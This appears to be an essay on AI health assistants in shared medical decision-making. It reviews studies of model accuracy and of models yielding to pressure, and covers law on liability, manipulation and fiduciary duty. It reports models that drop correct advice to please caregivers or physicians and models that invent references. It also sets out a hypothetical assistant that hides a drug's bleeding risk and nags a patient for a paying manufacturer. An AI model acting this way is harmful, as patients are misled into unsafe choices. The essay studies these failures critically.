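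Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, built such a tool for young people with a long-term joint disease, using OpenAI's o3 model. It combined a questionnaire about the patient's preferences with plain-language information and a suggested treatment. Three specialists rated its output for ten real cases, from which the researchers had removed identifying details:

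| What the specialists rated | Ratings of acceptable or better |
|---|---|
| Safety | 97% |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 97% |
| Suitability of the treatment | 70% |
| Factual consistency | 60% |

In three cases, the specialists thought the tool had misread the patient's history. It recommended methotrexate because the drug had apparently worked before, when in fact the patient had been taking it with a second drug. The tool's recommendation matched each specialist's in only one case out of ten. But the specialists matched one another in one case at most, so their disagreement with the tool is weak evidence that it was wrong.

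The 34 patients who took part liked the questionnaire because it made them think before an appointment, and some expected to feel less silly asking questions. When asked whether the tool would help them choose a medicine, 52% answered "maybe". Unlike a conventional decision aid, it recommends a treatment instead of setting out the options evenly. A patient who has been told it is a decision aid may not realise that it is advising her.

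Even when a model's answer acknowledges a patient's values, its recommendation may hardly change. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models a cancer case and a heart case. Each case ended with either no stated preference or one of twelve statements, such as that the patient valued quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Without any stated preference, the average rating was 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. Two patients with the same illness might therefore get quite different starting advice from different models.

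How much the advice *should* change is a separate question. If a treatment is clearly best on any reasonable view, a model can sensibly ignore a mild preference for fewer tablets. Basu did not ask doctors to respond to the same statements, so there is no human standard for comparison, and the sample was tiny. The more useful result is that asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make its advice more responsive to them. Patients could see a model discuss their values and wrongly assume that its advice reflects them.

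There is little evidence so far that language models help patients understand more. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, found the best evidence for conventional interactive tools, which improved understanding in 11 of the 13 cases examined in one earlier review. Studies of language models have mostly assessed documents rather than patients' understanding. GPT-4 lowered the reading level of American consent forms from roughly that of a second-year university student to that of a 14-year-old, but none of the studies showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, the model's shorter sentences were easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower than the originals.

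People can also feel surer of a decision without knowing more about it. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a small pilot trial in which people who used a chatbot to learn about genetic testing for hereditary cancer scored 33 out of 100 on decisional conflict, compared with 53 for those who received usual care. Their knowledge rose by about half a point out of ten, no more than the other group's. If a larger trial finds the same, it would suggest that the chatbot makes people more comfortable with their decisions but no better informed than usual care does.

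The main disadvantage of a conversational aid is that no one can check its text in advance. Reviewers can read every slide of the Indiana aid, test it on patients and correct the mismatched time spans once for everyone. A language model writes a new answer each time, and Koliou and colleagues warn that it may answer the same question differently when a patient repeats or rewords it. It may also leave something out or offer false reassurance. An expert panel can check a sample of its conversations but can't check a particular patient's conversation in advance.

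Koliou and colleagues suggest limiting the model to approved material. Their example instruction is to rewrite a hospital's leaflet in plain language, keep every risk, number and time span, and refer the patient to the surgical team if information is missing. This keeps much of the safety of a fixed aid, though they caution that no instruction guarantees it. It also prevents the assistant from answering some of the questions the conversation was meant to address. The woman who refused the blood thinner could read the approved figures for stroke and bleeding and ask the assistant to explain them. If she then asked whether her brother's bleed makes her own more likely, and the leaflet did not cover family history, the assistant would have to refer her to her doctor.

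## Who knows what is best for the patient?

*Beneficent Persuasion* allows a doctor to go beyond balanced information and steer a patient only when one option clearly serves the patient's own goals. To follow that rule, a doctor or an AI health assistant has to know what each treatment is likely to do and what the patient wants from it. An adviser who is wrong about either will steer the patient to the wrong treatment, and a more persuasive adviser will do more harm.

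### How well clinicians know what patients want

*Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the British health charity the King's Fund, tells the stories of two women who have breast surgery. Linda never had cancer; the hospital mixed up her biopsy results. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have cancer. She dreads surgery, but her surgeon insists. Afterwards she learns that a friend of the same age refused surgery and took hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have done the same if she had known she could. The hospital investigates Linda's case at once, but nobody investigates Susan's because nobody else knows that anything went wrong. Mulley and colleagues call hers a "silent misdiagnosis".

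In their formula, the choice of treatment depends on two diagnoses, the ordinary medical one and a *preference diagnosis*, which is the doctor's inference about what the patient would choose if she were fully informed. Doctors appear to be poor at inferring this. In one study they cite, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

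These figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients said, so they don't show how often a doctor misjudges her own patient, whom she can ask. *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis* matched patients with their own doctors. In 285 of 518 cases (55%), the doctor judged correctly whether the patient wanted to know the risk of dying within a year. The doctors would have been right in 69% of cases if they had assumed that every patient wanted to know, but wrong about all 161 who did not.

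The mistakes may also lean towards cancer drugs. In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a 2026 study of metastatic pancreatic cancer, clinicians usually preferred the same treatment as patients who wanted cancer drugs, but agreed much less often with patients who wanted only supportive care. Patients clearly suited to supportive care were unlikely to receive the aid, so this gap may partly reflect who took part. Findings for people with several long-term illnesses are more mixed. *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians* found low agreement about priorities in three studies and high agreement in two. But one of the "high" results was that a GP's first or second priority fell in the same disease group as the patient's in 54.9% of cases, which is a generous standard.

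A doctor's own experience can also interfere with judging what is best for a patient. In the BMJ summary *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), Mulley and colleagues warn doctors against asking "What would I do in this situation?", because the patient may weigh the risks differently, and against assuming that the best treatment is the one they specialise in. They offer no experiment to support either warning, but regional differences in treatment are suggestive. In England in 2010, the rate at which patients with stable angina had a procedure to open their heart arteries varied nearly tenfold between local health authorities. Mulley and colleagues think that when doctors are unsure what patients want, or what a treatment does, they tend to use whatever is available locally.

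In *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, Canadian physicians said that a perceived risk of bleeding or falls would make them less likely to prescribe warfarin, and the weight they gave to falls differed between specialties. The doctor of the woman who refused the blood thinner may therefore see her fear as reasonable or excessive depending partly on how much the doctor worries about bleeding.

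Preference diagnosis also has a weakness. No patient is ever fully informed, so a doctor can dismiss any refusal by claiming that the patient would change her mind if she knew more. Mulley and colleagues guard against this by making the diagnosis provisional. The doctor starts from data on what similar patients want, explains the options, watches how this patient reacts, and holds back a recommendation if the patient is still unsure what matters to her. These data barely existed in 2012. The conversation is a better safeguard than the data, because a patient who still refuses after hearing the facts has given strong evidence of what she wants.

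### How well language models know the medicine

Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick scored highest, at about 90% overall, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lowest, at 78%. Gemini-1.5-Pro got 88% of the English questions right but only 46% of the Chinese ones. On 100 questions matched across the languages, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each scored about the same in every language, so differences between the question sets probably explain some of the gap between languages.

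The models were best at correcting misconceptions (93.0%) and weaker on dosing and recommendations (82.5%), the largest group of questions. Chen and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers and found that nearly half were too general and ignored a condition specific to the vaccine. About a third broke a rule on dosing intervals, contraindications or age. One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over, who need three, and another missed that pregnancy rules out a live vaccine. Such an assistant could correct a hesitant pregnant woman's misconception about a live vaccine and then wrongly recommend it to her.

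These were multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark than the questions people type. The models are also old. The study's newer models had higher odds of answering correctly (odds ratio 1.57), although GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues class as an earlier model, did as well as any. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek averaged 93% on vaccine questions in Polish.

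Results on patients' own questions used to be much worse. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, who gave four chatbots questions from patients seeking medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on newer models, which answered patient-centred questions about breathing problems:

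| Share of 150 answers | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The two studies used different questions and standards, so they can't show exactly how much models have improved. The choice of model still matters, since Grok 4.1 made three times as many major safety errors as ChatGPT-5.5.

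An assistant that tries to persuade a patient needs to give her reasons she can check as well as correct answers, because an invented reference looks to her like a good reason. In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of the references it supplied, depending on the question, and DeepSeek-V3.2 invented between 10% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

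An operator can also restrict what a well-informed model tells people. In September 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The same day, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. The physician Céline Gounder put 37 health questions to it. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* points out that its answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Restricting a model to approved material makes it safer only if the people who approve the material are careful with the evidence.

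### Whether models find out what the patient wants

An AI health assistant has time to ask a patient about her goals, but models often don't. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, simulated conversations in which an adult child asks a model for advice about an older parent's care and wants something worse than the recommended treatment. A second model checked whether the adviser had asked what the parent wanted or had recommended finding out. The adviser had done so in 17.5% of the final replies that kept to appropriate care, and in 12.6% of the replies that first departed from it. These figures are low, though checking one reply per conversation may miss questions the adviser asked earlier.

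In Basu's experiment, patients' stated values changed the models' advice only a little. The experiment also measured whether the advice shifted in the direction each statement implied. It did so every time for DeepSeek-R1, 75% of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 62.5% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 also started from a more aggressive position for the heart patient (4 out of 5) than for the cancer patient (3). With only two cases, that difference could be due to the cases rather than the model.

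A model also brings its own priorities to a decision. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases that each force a choice between two reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. The options trade off autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice against one another. Twenty-five American physicians chose once per case, and 12 models each chose ten times per case. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and models were no less consistent in cases where physicians disagreed more.

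The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a single doctor asked the same question ten times would probably repeat herself too. Most of the models' priorities also fell within the physicians' range. But where doctors split 55 to 45, a patient who sees a second doctor has about an even chance of hearing different advice (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.5). A patient who asks the same model again will nearly always hear the same advice, and so will everyone else who asks it. Chandak and colleagues warn that one widely used model would spread its priorities to many patients. The models did differ from one another, so asking a second model might help.

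The cases also stated what the patient or family wanted and left no room for more questions. They can show how a model ranks values, but not whether it could learn what a particular woman cares about by talking to her. Earp and others have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a model that would estimate what a given patient would choose. Basu points out that the proposal included no measurements of how models respond to patients' values.

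### Keeping to sound advice under pressure

An adviser who knows the medicine and the patient's goals can still fail her by dropping good advice when someone objects. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* tested this in three models with 308 multiple-choice clinical questions. When a physician's answer differed from the one the model would otherwise have given, how often the model switched depended on who the answer came from. GPT-4o switched to a medical student's answer in 2.0% of cases and to a specialist's in 12.8%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%.

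In another test, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and told it that it was wrong, without giving a reason or another answer. These are the shares of correct answers that the models abandoned:

| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| A hospital review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |

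Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer than GPT-4o but gave way to three physicians four times as often. When the message added that the current guideline supported the model's answer, the rates fell below 1% for all three models, though none of them checked whether such a guideline existed.

Arguments swayed GPT-4o far more than rank did. GPT-4o abandoned 31.2% of its correct answers when the objection came with a plausible but false argument, compared with 1.2% when it came with no argument. GPT-4o had itself written the false arguments, on instruction, before the test. A sound argument led it to correct 93.5% of its wrong answers. A good adviser should respond to arguments, but GPT-4o too often accepted bad ones. The study did not test how often doctors would fall for the same arguments.

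Patients and families apply a different kind of pressure, since they usually say what they want rather than argue about a diagnosis. Mishra and colleagues built 450 cases from clinical guidelines for older people, children and animals. A simulated caregiver talked to each model for up to five turns. In some conversations the caregiver only asked follow-up questions, while in others the caregiver kept asking for a worse option. Another model judged the advice. The table counts only cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate:

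| Model | Inappropriate advice within five turns, neutral caregiver | Same, caregiver wants a worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The two GPT-5.6 models did best, but even they gave in in about a third of cases. Much of the inappropriate advice began at the second turn. Claude Sonnet 5 had given such advice in 7.1% of cases after its first reply and in 42.0% after its second. In one conversation, it offered a parent unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who spat up, while still stating its objections to the drug.

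The table probably exaggerates the problem. Two medical trainees reviewed some of the conversations. The caregiver's preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the judging model's ratings of the same conversations. The simulated caregivers also never let the matter drop, whereas many real ones would.

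In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues had the patient, rather than the adult child, ask for the worse option. The models gave way about as often. That is odd, because a competent adult may refuse good care for herself, but a daughter has much less right to refuse it for her father. Telling the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes helped somewhat. In the cases about children, with caregivers who also pressed their point in various ways, it cut the rate of giving way from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

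Models don't always give way. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT recommended the vaccine. When the testers asked what to tell a doctor to support refusing it, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history. When they asked for papers on the vaccine's health risks, it said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from discredited ones, but listed none. A parent who wants to weigh the risks is entitled to that list. The testers also asked for help in convincing a sceptical relative, and one of ChatGPT's five suggestions was a "regret test", much like the imagined regret that *Beneficent Persuasion* recommends.

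### Giving way as a failure of care

An assistant that pushes too hard replaces the patient's judgement with its own, but one that gives in also fails her, because it repeats her first opinion back to her as if it were medical advice. Suppose the woman who refused the blood thinner asks an assistant whether she was right, describes her brother's bleed several times, and finally gets it to agree. She now believes she has a second opinion that contradicts her doctor's, and may see no reason to raise the subject again. Like Susan's surgery, this is a silent mistake. She leaves satisfied, so a company that measured only satisfaction would count the conversation as a success.

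Making models stubborn would not solve this. A patient who objects is sometimes correcting a real error, and when GPT-4o started with a wrong answer, a bare objection led it to the right one only 19.6% of the time. A caregiver may also have a good reason to object. Of the ways Mishra and colleagues tried to press a point, saying that the recommended care was hard to manage worked best on every model, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave way in 65.2% of those cases. A family that can't manage a plan does need a different one, but it should be the best plan they can manage, not simply the one they asked for.

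The patient decides whether to take the drug, and the assistant can accept her refusal the first time. It should change its recommendation only if she gives it a reason to. If she mentions a stomach ulcer of her own, her risk of bleeding is higher than the assistant assumed. If she says she would rather risk a stroke than go through what her brother did, the drug may no longer be the better choice for her, given her goals. But if she only says for the fifth time that she doesn't want it, the assistant can respect that and still tell her that the evidence favours taking it for someone with her risks.

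## Who answers for persuasion that goes wrong?

Some advisers push a patient into the wrong choice, or into the right one by unfair means. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation sees a second doctor, a cardiologist. He tells her that a blood thinner would cut her risk of stroke by 60% but does not mention the risk of bleeding. When she hesitates, he says that his clinic has no room for patients who ignore its advice. He also does not mention that the drug's manufacturer pays him to give lectures. She starts the tablets, and two months later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

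### What stands behind a clinician

The cardiologist has broken the written rules of his profession. The American Medical Association's code of ethics (2022) gives patients the right to refuse any recommended treatment, get a second opinion, see their records and hear about their doctor's conflicts of interest. Doctors also may not drop a patient who still needs treatment without giving fair notice and helping them find another doctor, so the cardiologist could not simply have carried out his threat.

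In Britain, the General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent* forbids doctors to pressure patients. It also requires doctors to give reasons for a recommendation and describe the reasonable alternatives. A doctor may withhold information only if sharing it would cause the patient serious harm, and the chance that the patient will refuse treatment does not count as serious harm.

The main sanction behind a doctor's professional code is losing the licence to practise. The General Medical Council's *Consent* (2008), which the current guidance replaced in 2020, warned doctors that "serious or persistent failure" to follow it would put their registration at risk. One bad consultation might not meet that threshold.

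If the doctor works in the United States, the patient can complain to the state medical board, but her prospects depend on where she lives. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, compares how often the boards act. Ohio had the highest rate, at 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licensed doctors, and Indiana the lowest, at 0.17, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*. Most doctors deserve no discipline, so low rates alone would not prove much, but Public Citizen attributes a gap this wide to the boards because it sees no reason to think that one state's doctors behave much worse than another's.

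She could also sue for negligence. Since *Montgomery*, a British court would expect him to have told her about bleeding, and courts can be strict about the accuracy of figures. MDDUS's *Consent*, advice from an organisation that defends doctors against claims, describes a patient who was told his chance of success was at least 90%, when the experts agreed it was about 85%. The judge thought the difference could have mattered to that particular patient, and the error undermined his consent.

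But negligence law compensates people only for harm. If the woman had taken the tablets for years without a bleed, she would have had nothing to claim for, although he had bullied her just the same. Even with a bleed, she would have to persuade the court that she would have refused the tablets if she had known the risk, though her earlier refusal would help.

The lecture fees also matter because the law in many places treats a doctor as a fiduciary, who must put the patient's interests first and can breach that duty without causing harm. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict. By that reasoning, the cardiologist wronged the woman on the day he recommended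 the drug, whether or not she later bled. But she can act on it only if she finds out about the fees, and the disclosure rule relies on him to tell her.

Medical records and colleagues can reveal such things. She can ask for her notes, and the hospital doctors who treat the bleed may wonder why nobody warned her. But the cardiologist wrote the notes, and he can write "risks discussed, patient agreed" in five seconds. A nurse who overheard the threat could report him, though most consultations have no witness. Nearly all these checks depend on somebody complaining, and a patient who gave in to a doctor's authority may not realise she has grounds to.

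### The same pressure from a chatbot

Now suppose an AI health assistant on her phone does all this. It quotes the 60%, leaves out the bleeding and asks again every evening until she agrees, and the company that runs it takes money from the manufacturer.

The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* explains that when a doctor sends a patient messages drafted by a clinic's software, the doctor is legally responsible for them. A consumer chatbot advises users with no clinician in between. When someone acts on its bad advice, it is unclear whether the company is responsible for the result or the user must bear it alone.

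The woman's most likely remedy is to sue the company over a defective product. Families have begun to bring such claims after suicides. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claim against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, to proceed after the death of her 14-year-old son. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. The parents of a 16-year-old made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. These cases concern teenagers in crisis, and they offer little guidance for an adult who took a drug that her own doctor had also recommended. She would have to show that the missing warning was a defect in the product, and the company would point to the line under the chat window telling users to consult a doctor.

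European patients will soon have a clearer legal claim because a new EU directive counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

A chatbot has no professional licence that can be revoked, so American states have started to regulate what companies can offer without one. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products to use titles or phrases implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice, and lets the professional licensing boards enforce the ban. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering psychotherapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as paperwork but may not let it treat clients, and each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $10,000.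 Neither law would help the woman, because her assistant never called itself a doctor and advice about a blood thinner is not psychotherapy.

Utah is trying an approach closer to how hospitals supervise junior doctors. In a state pilot that began in 2026, an AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, and physicians check its early decisions more closely than its later ones. But a reviewer who sees only the prescription would not know how the system persuaded a reluctant patient to keep taking the drug.

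Unlike the cardiologist's patient, the woman has a word-for-word record of the conversation on her phone, so she can prove that the assistant never mentioned bleeding. But she can't see the instructions the company gave the model, or whether the manufacturer influenced them.

### The American College of Physicians on AI

Doctors' own organisations have begun to write AI into their professional rules. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, published a position paper on 31 August 2026. AI cannot be accountable to patients, it argues, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), nor can it come to appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with her. The paper takes four positions:

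1. AI must support the relationship between patient and physician, not weaken it.
2. Physicians must recommit themselves to the skills of caring and learn the new ones that AI requires.
3. AI must leave room for the physician's independent judgement.
4. Physicians, together with clinics and health systems, must find and reduce bias in algorithms.

epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians (ACP) would allow AI to act on its own only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and always with a clinician available to be brought in. Starting a 74-year-old on an anticoagulant is not a simple, low-risk decision. The college also wants doctors to err on the side of telling patients when they use AI, and ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) adds that doctors remain responsible when they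 use it.

If the woman's clinic had supplied the assistant, these principles would give her a named person to complain about. But the college can guide only physicians, and the company behind a general chatbot has no reason to follow its guidance. The paper describes the US Food and Drug Administration's review of AI devices as still quite limited, so it proposes that hospitals and health systems govern the tools they use, but that would not cover an app she downloaded herself either.

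### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Device regulators could demand evidence before a product reaches patients. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) works out how EU law would treat a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. The law classifies a product by what its maker intends it to do. A wooden stick is a food accessory when it holds an ice lolly and a medical device when a doctor uses it to hold down a tongue.

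The medical device rules probably don't cover a chatbot that explains what a stroke is, but they probably do cover one that tells a user "Since you have high blood pressure, remember to take anticoagulants", because it applies medical knowledge to the user's condition. A chatbot whose replies support decisions about treatment belongs in at least class IIa, the second of four risk classes. Its maker must then produce clinical evidence, run a quality management system and submit to outside review. The class is higher if a mistake could cause serious deterioration in health or death.

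As of September 2024, no regulator in the EU, the United States or Australia had approved any of the 1,055 customised health chatbots in one count, although 59% of them presented themselves as some kind of medical expert. Prof. Valmed, a system that retrieves its answers from a controlled database, later became the first chatbot to gain a class IIb certificate.

General-purpose chatbots usually stay outside the rules because their makers do not intend them for medical use and include disclaimers. The woman may therefore get her most consequential advice from the product whose maker has the fewest obligations. The rules also give makers of health chatbots a reason to leave out useful features. For example, adding an automatic alert to a clinician when a user mentions suicide can be enough to make a chatbot a medical device.

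Regulation has a further gap when it comes to persuasion. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that regulators mostly assess what a chatbot is for, and that its tone matters only if it signals medical authority. Regulators could therefore put two assistants that remind people to take their tablets in the same class, even if one does it by making people feel guilty.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Guilt and deception come under a different law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The one on manipulation has four conditions, which the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out. All of them must hold:

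1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

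A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and anyone affected may complain to a national authority. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a model can pick up such techniques from its training data. But the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, since it carries the heaviest fines in the Act.

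The woman's assistant plausibly meets the first three conditions. It hid the bleeding risk, and she agreed to a drug she had refused. The fourth is harder to establish. She did bleed, but the company would reply that the drug prevents more strokes than it causes bleeds, so most of the people its assistant misled are better off.

One of the Commission's own examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, favours the company. The Commission places it outside the ban because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. The case is very close to the hidden "Brush your teeth!" message that troubled Hausman and Welch. The Commission says the ban is partly meant to protect autonomy, but manipulation that does people good can still fall outside it. Under *Montgomery*, by contrast, a doctor who hides a material risk has failed in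 his duty even if the treatment was the best one.

The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion. The system is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps the person evaluate it and choose freely. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, which the strictest writers on clinical persuasion would not allow.

The European Commission's *Recital 29* explains the Act's ban. The ban should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent" from the patient or a legal representative. The Commission takes this to mean that even subliminal techniques could be part of a patient's psychological treatment on these terms.

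European law allows AI to persuade patients as clinicians may, but only under the same conditions. Patients must consent to the technique as well as the treatment. A hospital could meet that requirement by telling stroke patients how its chatbot will try to motivate them and asking whether they agree. The company behind a general chatbot would find the conditions much harder to meet. If it avoids the medical device rules by insisting that its product is not medical, it can hardly answer an accusation of manipulation by claiming that it was giving medical treatment. Recitals are also not binding in themselves, and courts will have to decide how much this one permits.

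Marsfeldt and colleagues try to show designers where the border runs by pairing messages that a chatbot might send to a stroke survivor:

| Principle | Nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice open | Says that it is time for hand exercises and lets the patient pick when to begin | "Start your hand exercises now or your recovery will fail." |
| Explain the purpose | Mentions that the exercises are part of the patient's rehabilitation plan | "You should do your exercises now," with no reason given |
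| Keep claims in proportion | Says that the medicine helps recovery | "Taking your medication ensures you will never have another stroke." |
| Don't exploit fear or guilt | Suggests a shorter session to someone who feels tired | "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family." |
| Follow the user's own goals | Reminds a user who chose to walk every day, and asks if now is a good time | "You should be walking 10,000 steps a day, get going." |

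They also warn against invented statistics, such as a claim that 90% of similar patients never skip their exercise.

The pairs are a sound guide to good design but too strict a guide to the ban. Marsfeldt and colleagues say the Act would exclude the manipulative messages, but most of them probably wouldn't meet its harm condition. Many physiotherapists tell patients to get going, and no one is badly hurt by it. The false promise about strokes is the most dangerous message, since a patient who believes she can't have another stroke may ignore the signs of one.

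Rules on commercial influence would most easily apply to the woman's assistant. EU law restricts the promotion of prescription drugs to the public and bans hidden commercial influence on consumers. Marsfeldt and colleagues conclude that a chatbot may encourage patients to follow their clinician's prescription, but risks breaking these laws if it steers them towards a particular brand.

### Should the company owe its users loyalty?

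Under most of these laws, the woman has to show that something harmed her or that the company deceived her. Some writers would rather start where medicine does, with a duty to put her first. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty, so a system could favour an advertiser over its user without telling her. Erickson argues that companies that design such systems to behave like trusted advisers should take on an adviser's obligations, including acting in the user's best interests, keeping what she tells them private, and disclosing conflicts of interest, perhaps in a line at the top of the answer. If the conflict is serious enough, the system should decline to answer and explain why.

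Lange gives the more detailed argument:

1. The developer controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and can change either at any time.
2. Users can't inspect the training or tell whether an answer serves them or the developer.
3. Over weeks and months they come to rely on the assistant.
4. The developer invites that reliance, by building a system that presents itself as attentive to the user and on her side.
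5. Someone who invites another person to rely on him in this way has undertaken to act in that person's interest, and so owes her a fiduciary's duties.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. An employer also has great power over an employee's welfare, but does not owe her this kind of loyalty, because he never undertook to act for her. Lange lists four duties that follow. The developer must not put its own interests above the user's (*loyalty*), and it must look for harms that build up too slowly for any one user to notice (*care*). It must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including changes to the system (*candour*), and it may revise the system only for purposes that fit the relationship (*good faith*).

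Erickson argues that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and deploy an AI health assistant, and Lange places it on the developer from the start. This seems to fully answer the objection that a tool, like a hammer, cannot owe anyone loyalty, because patients expect loyalty only from the people who run a hospital, not from its computer. Erickson also replies that hammers do not give advice.

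The developer's own interests are a more serious obstacle. A company earns money when people keep using its assistant, and critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries argued that the platforms' whole business conflicts with such a duty. They also feared that the flattering label "fiduciary" would hinder stronger regulation. Lange's narrower proposal covers only assistants that people use at length and is meant to supplement regulation. Law firms and doctors make money too, as Erickson notes, and the law still holds them to their duties.

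Lange doubts that the comparison with doctors is so comforting. A financial adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, whereas a company may train its assistant on the same measure that earns it money. If the company can't remove that conflict, it has to neutralise it, for example by separating the engagement team from the team that shapes the answers and by letting outsiders review the training. If that fails too, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange is perhaps too generous to medicine, since a surgeon paid per operation also profits from her own recommendation.

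Not every commercial measure is disloyal on this account. Loyalty requires training on evidence that users benefit. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect stand-in for benefit, so relying on them is first a lapse of competence. One example would be an assistant that learns to agree with patients who are wrong about their treatment. The company becomes disloyal if it knows about the problem and leaves it alone because correcting people would drive them away.

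Lange's duties may not cover the woman on her way home, who put one question to a general chatbot. They depend on whether the developer built the system for continuing use and invited people to confide in it. Lange thinks that a general assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal details. If the woman had first opened the chatbot that afternoon, her claim would be much weaker, though the advice would be just as risky. Lange also admits that the duty of care would require the company to watch conversations more closely to spot harms that users miss, and people talking about their health may not welcome that.

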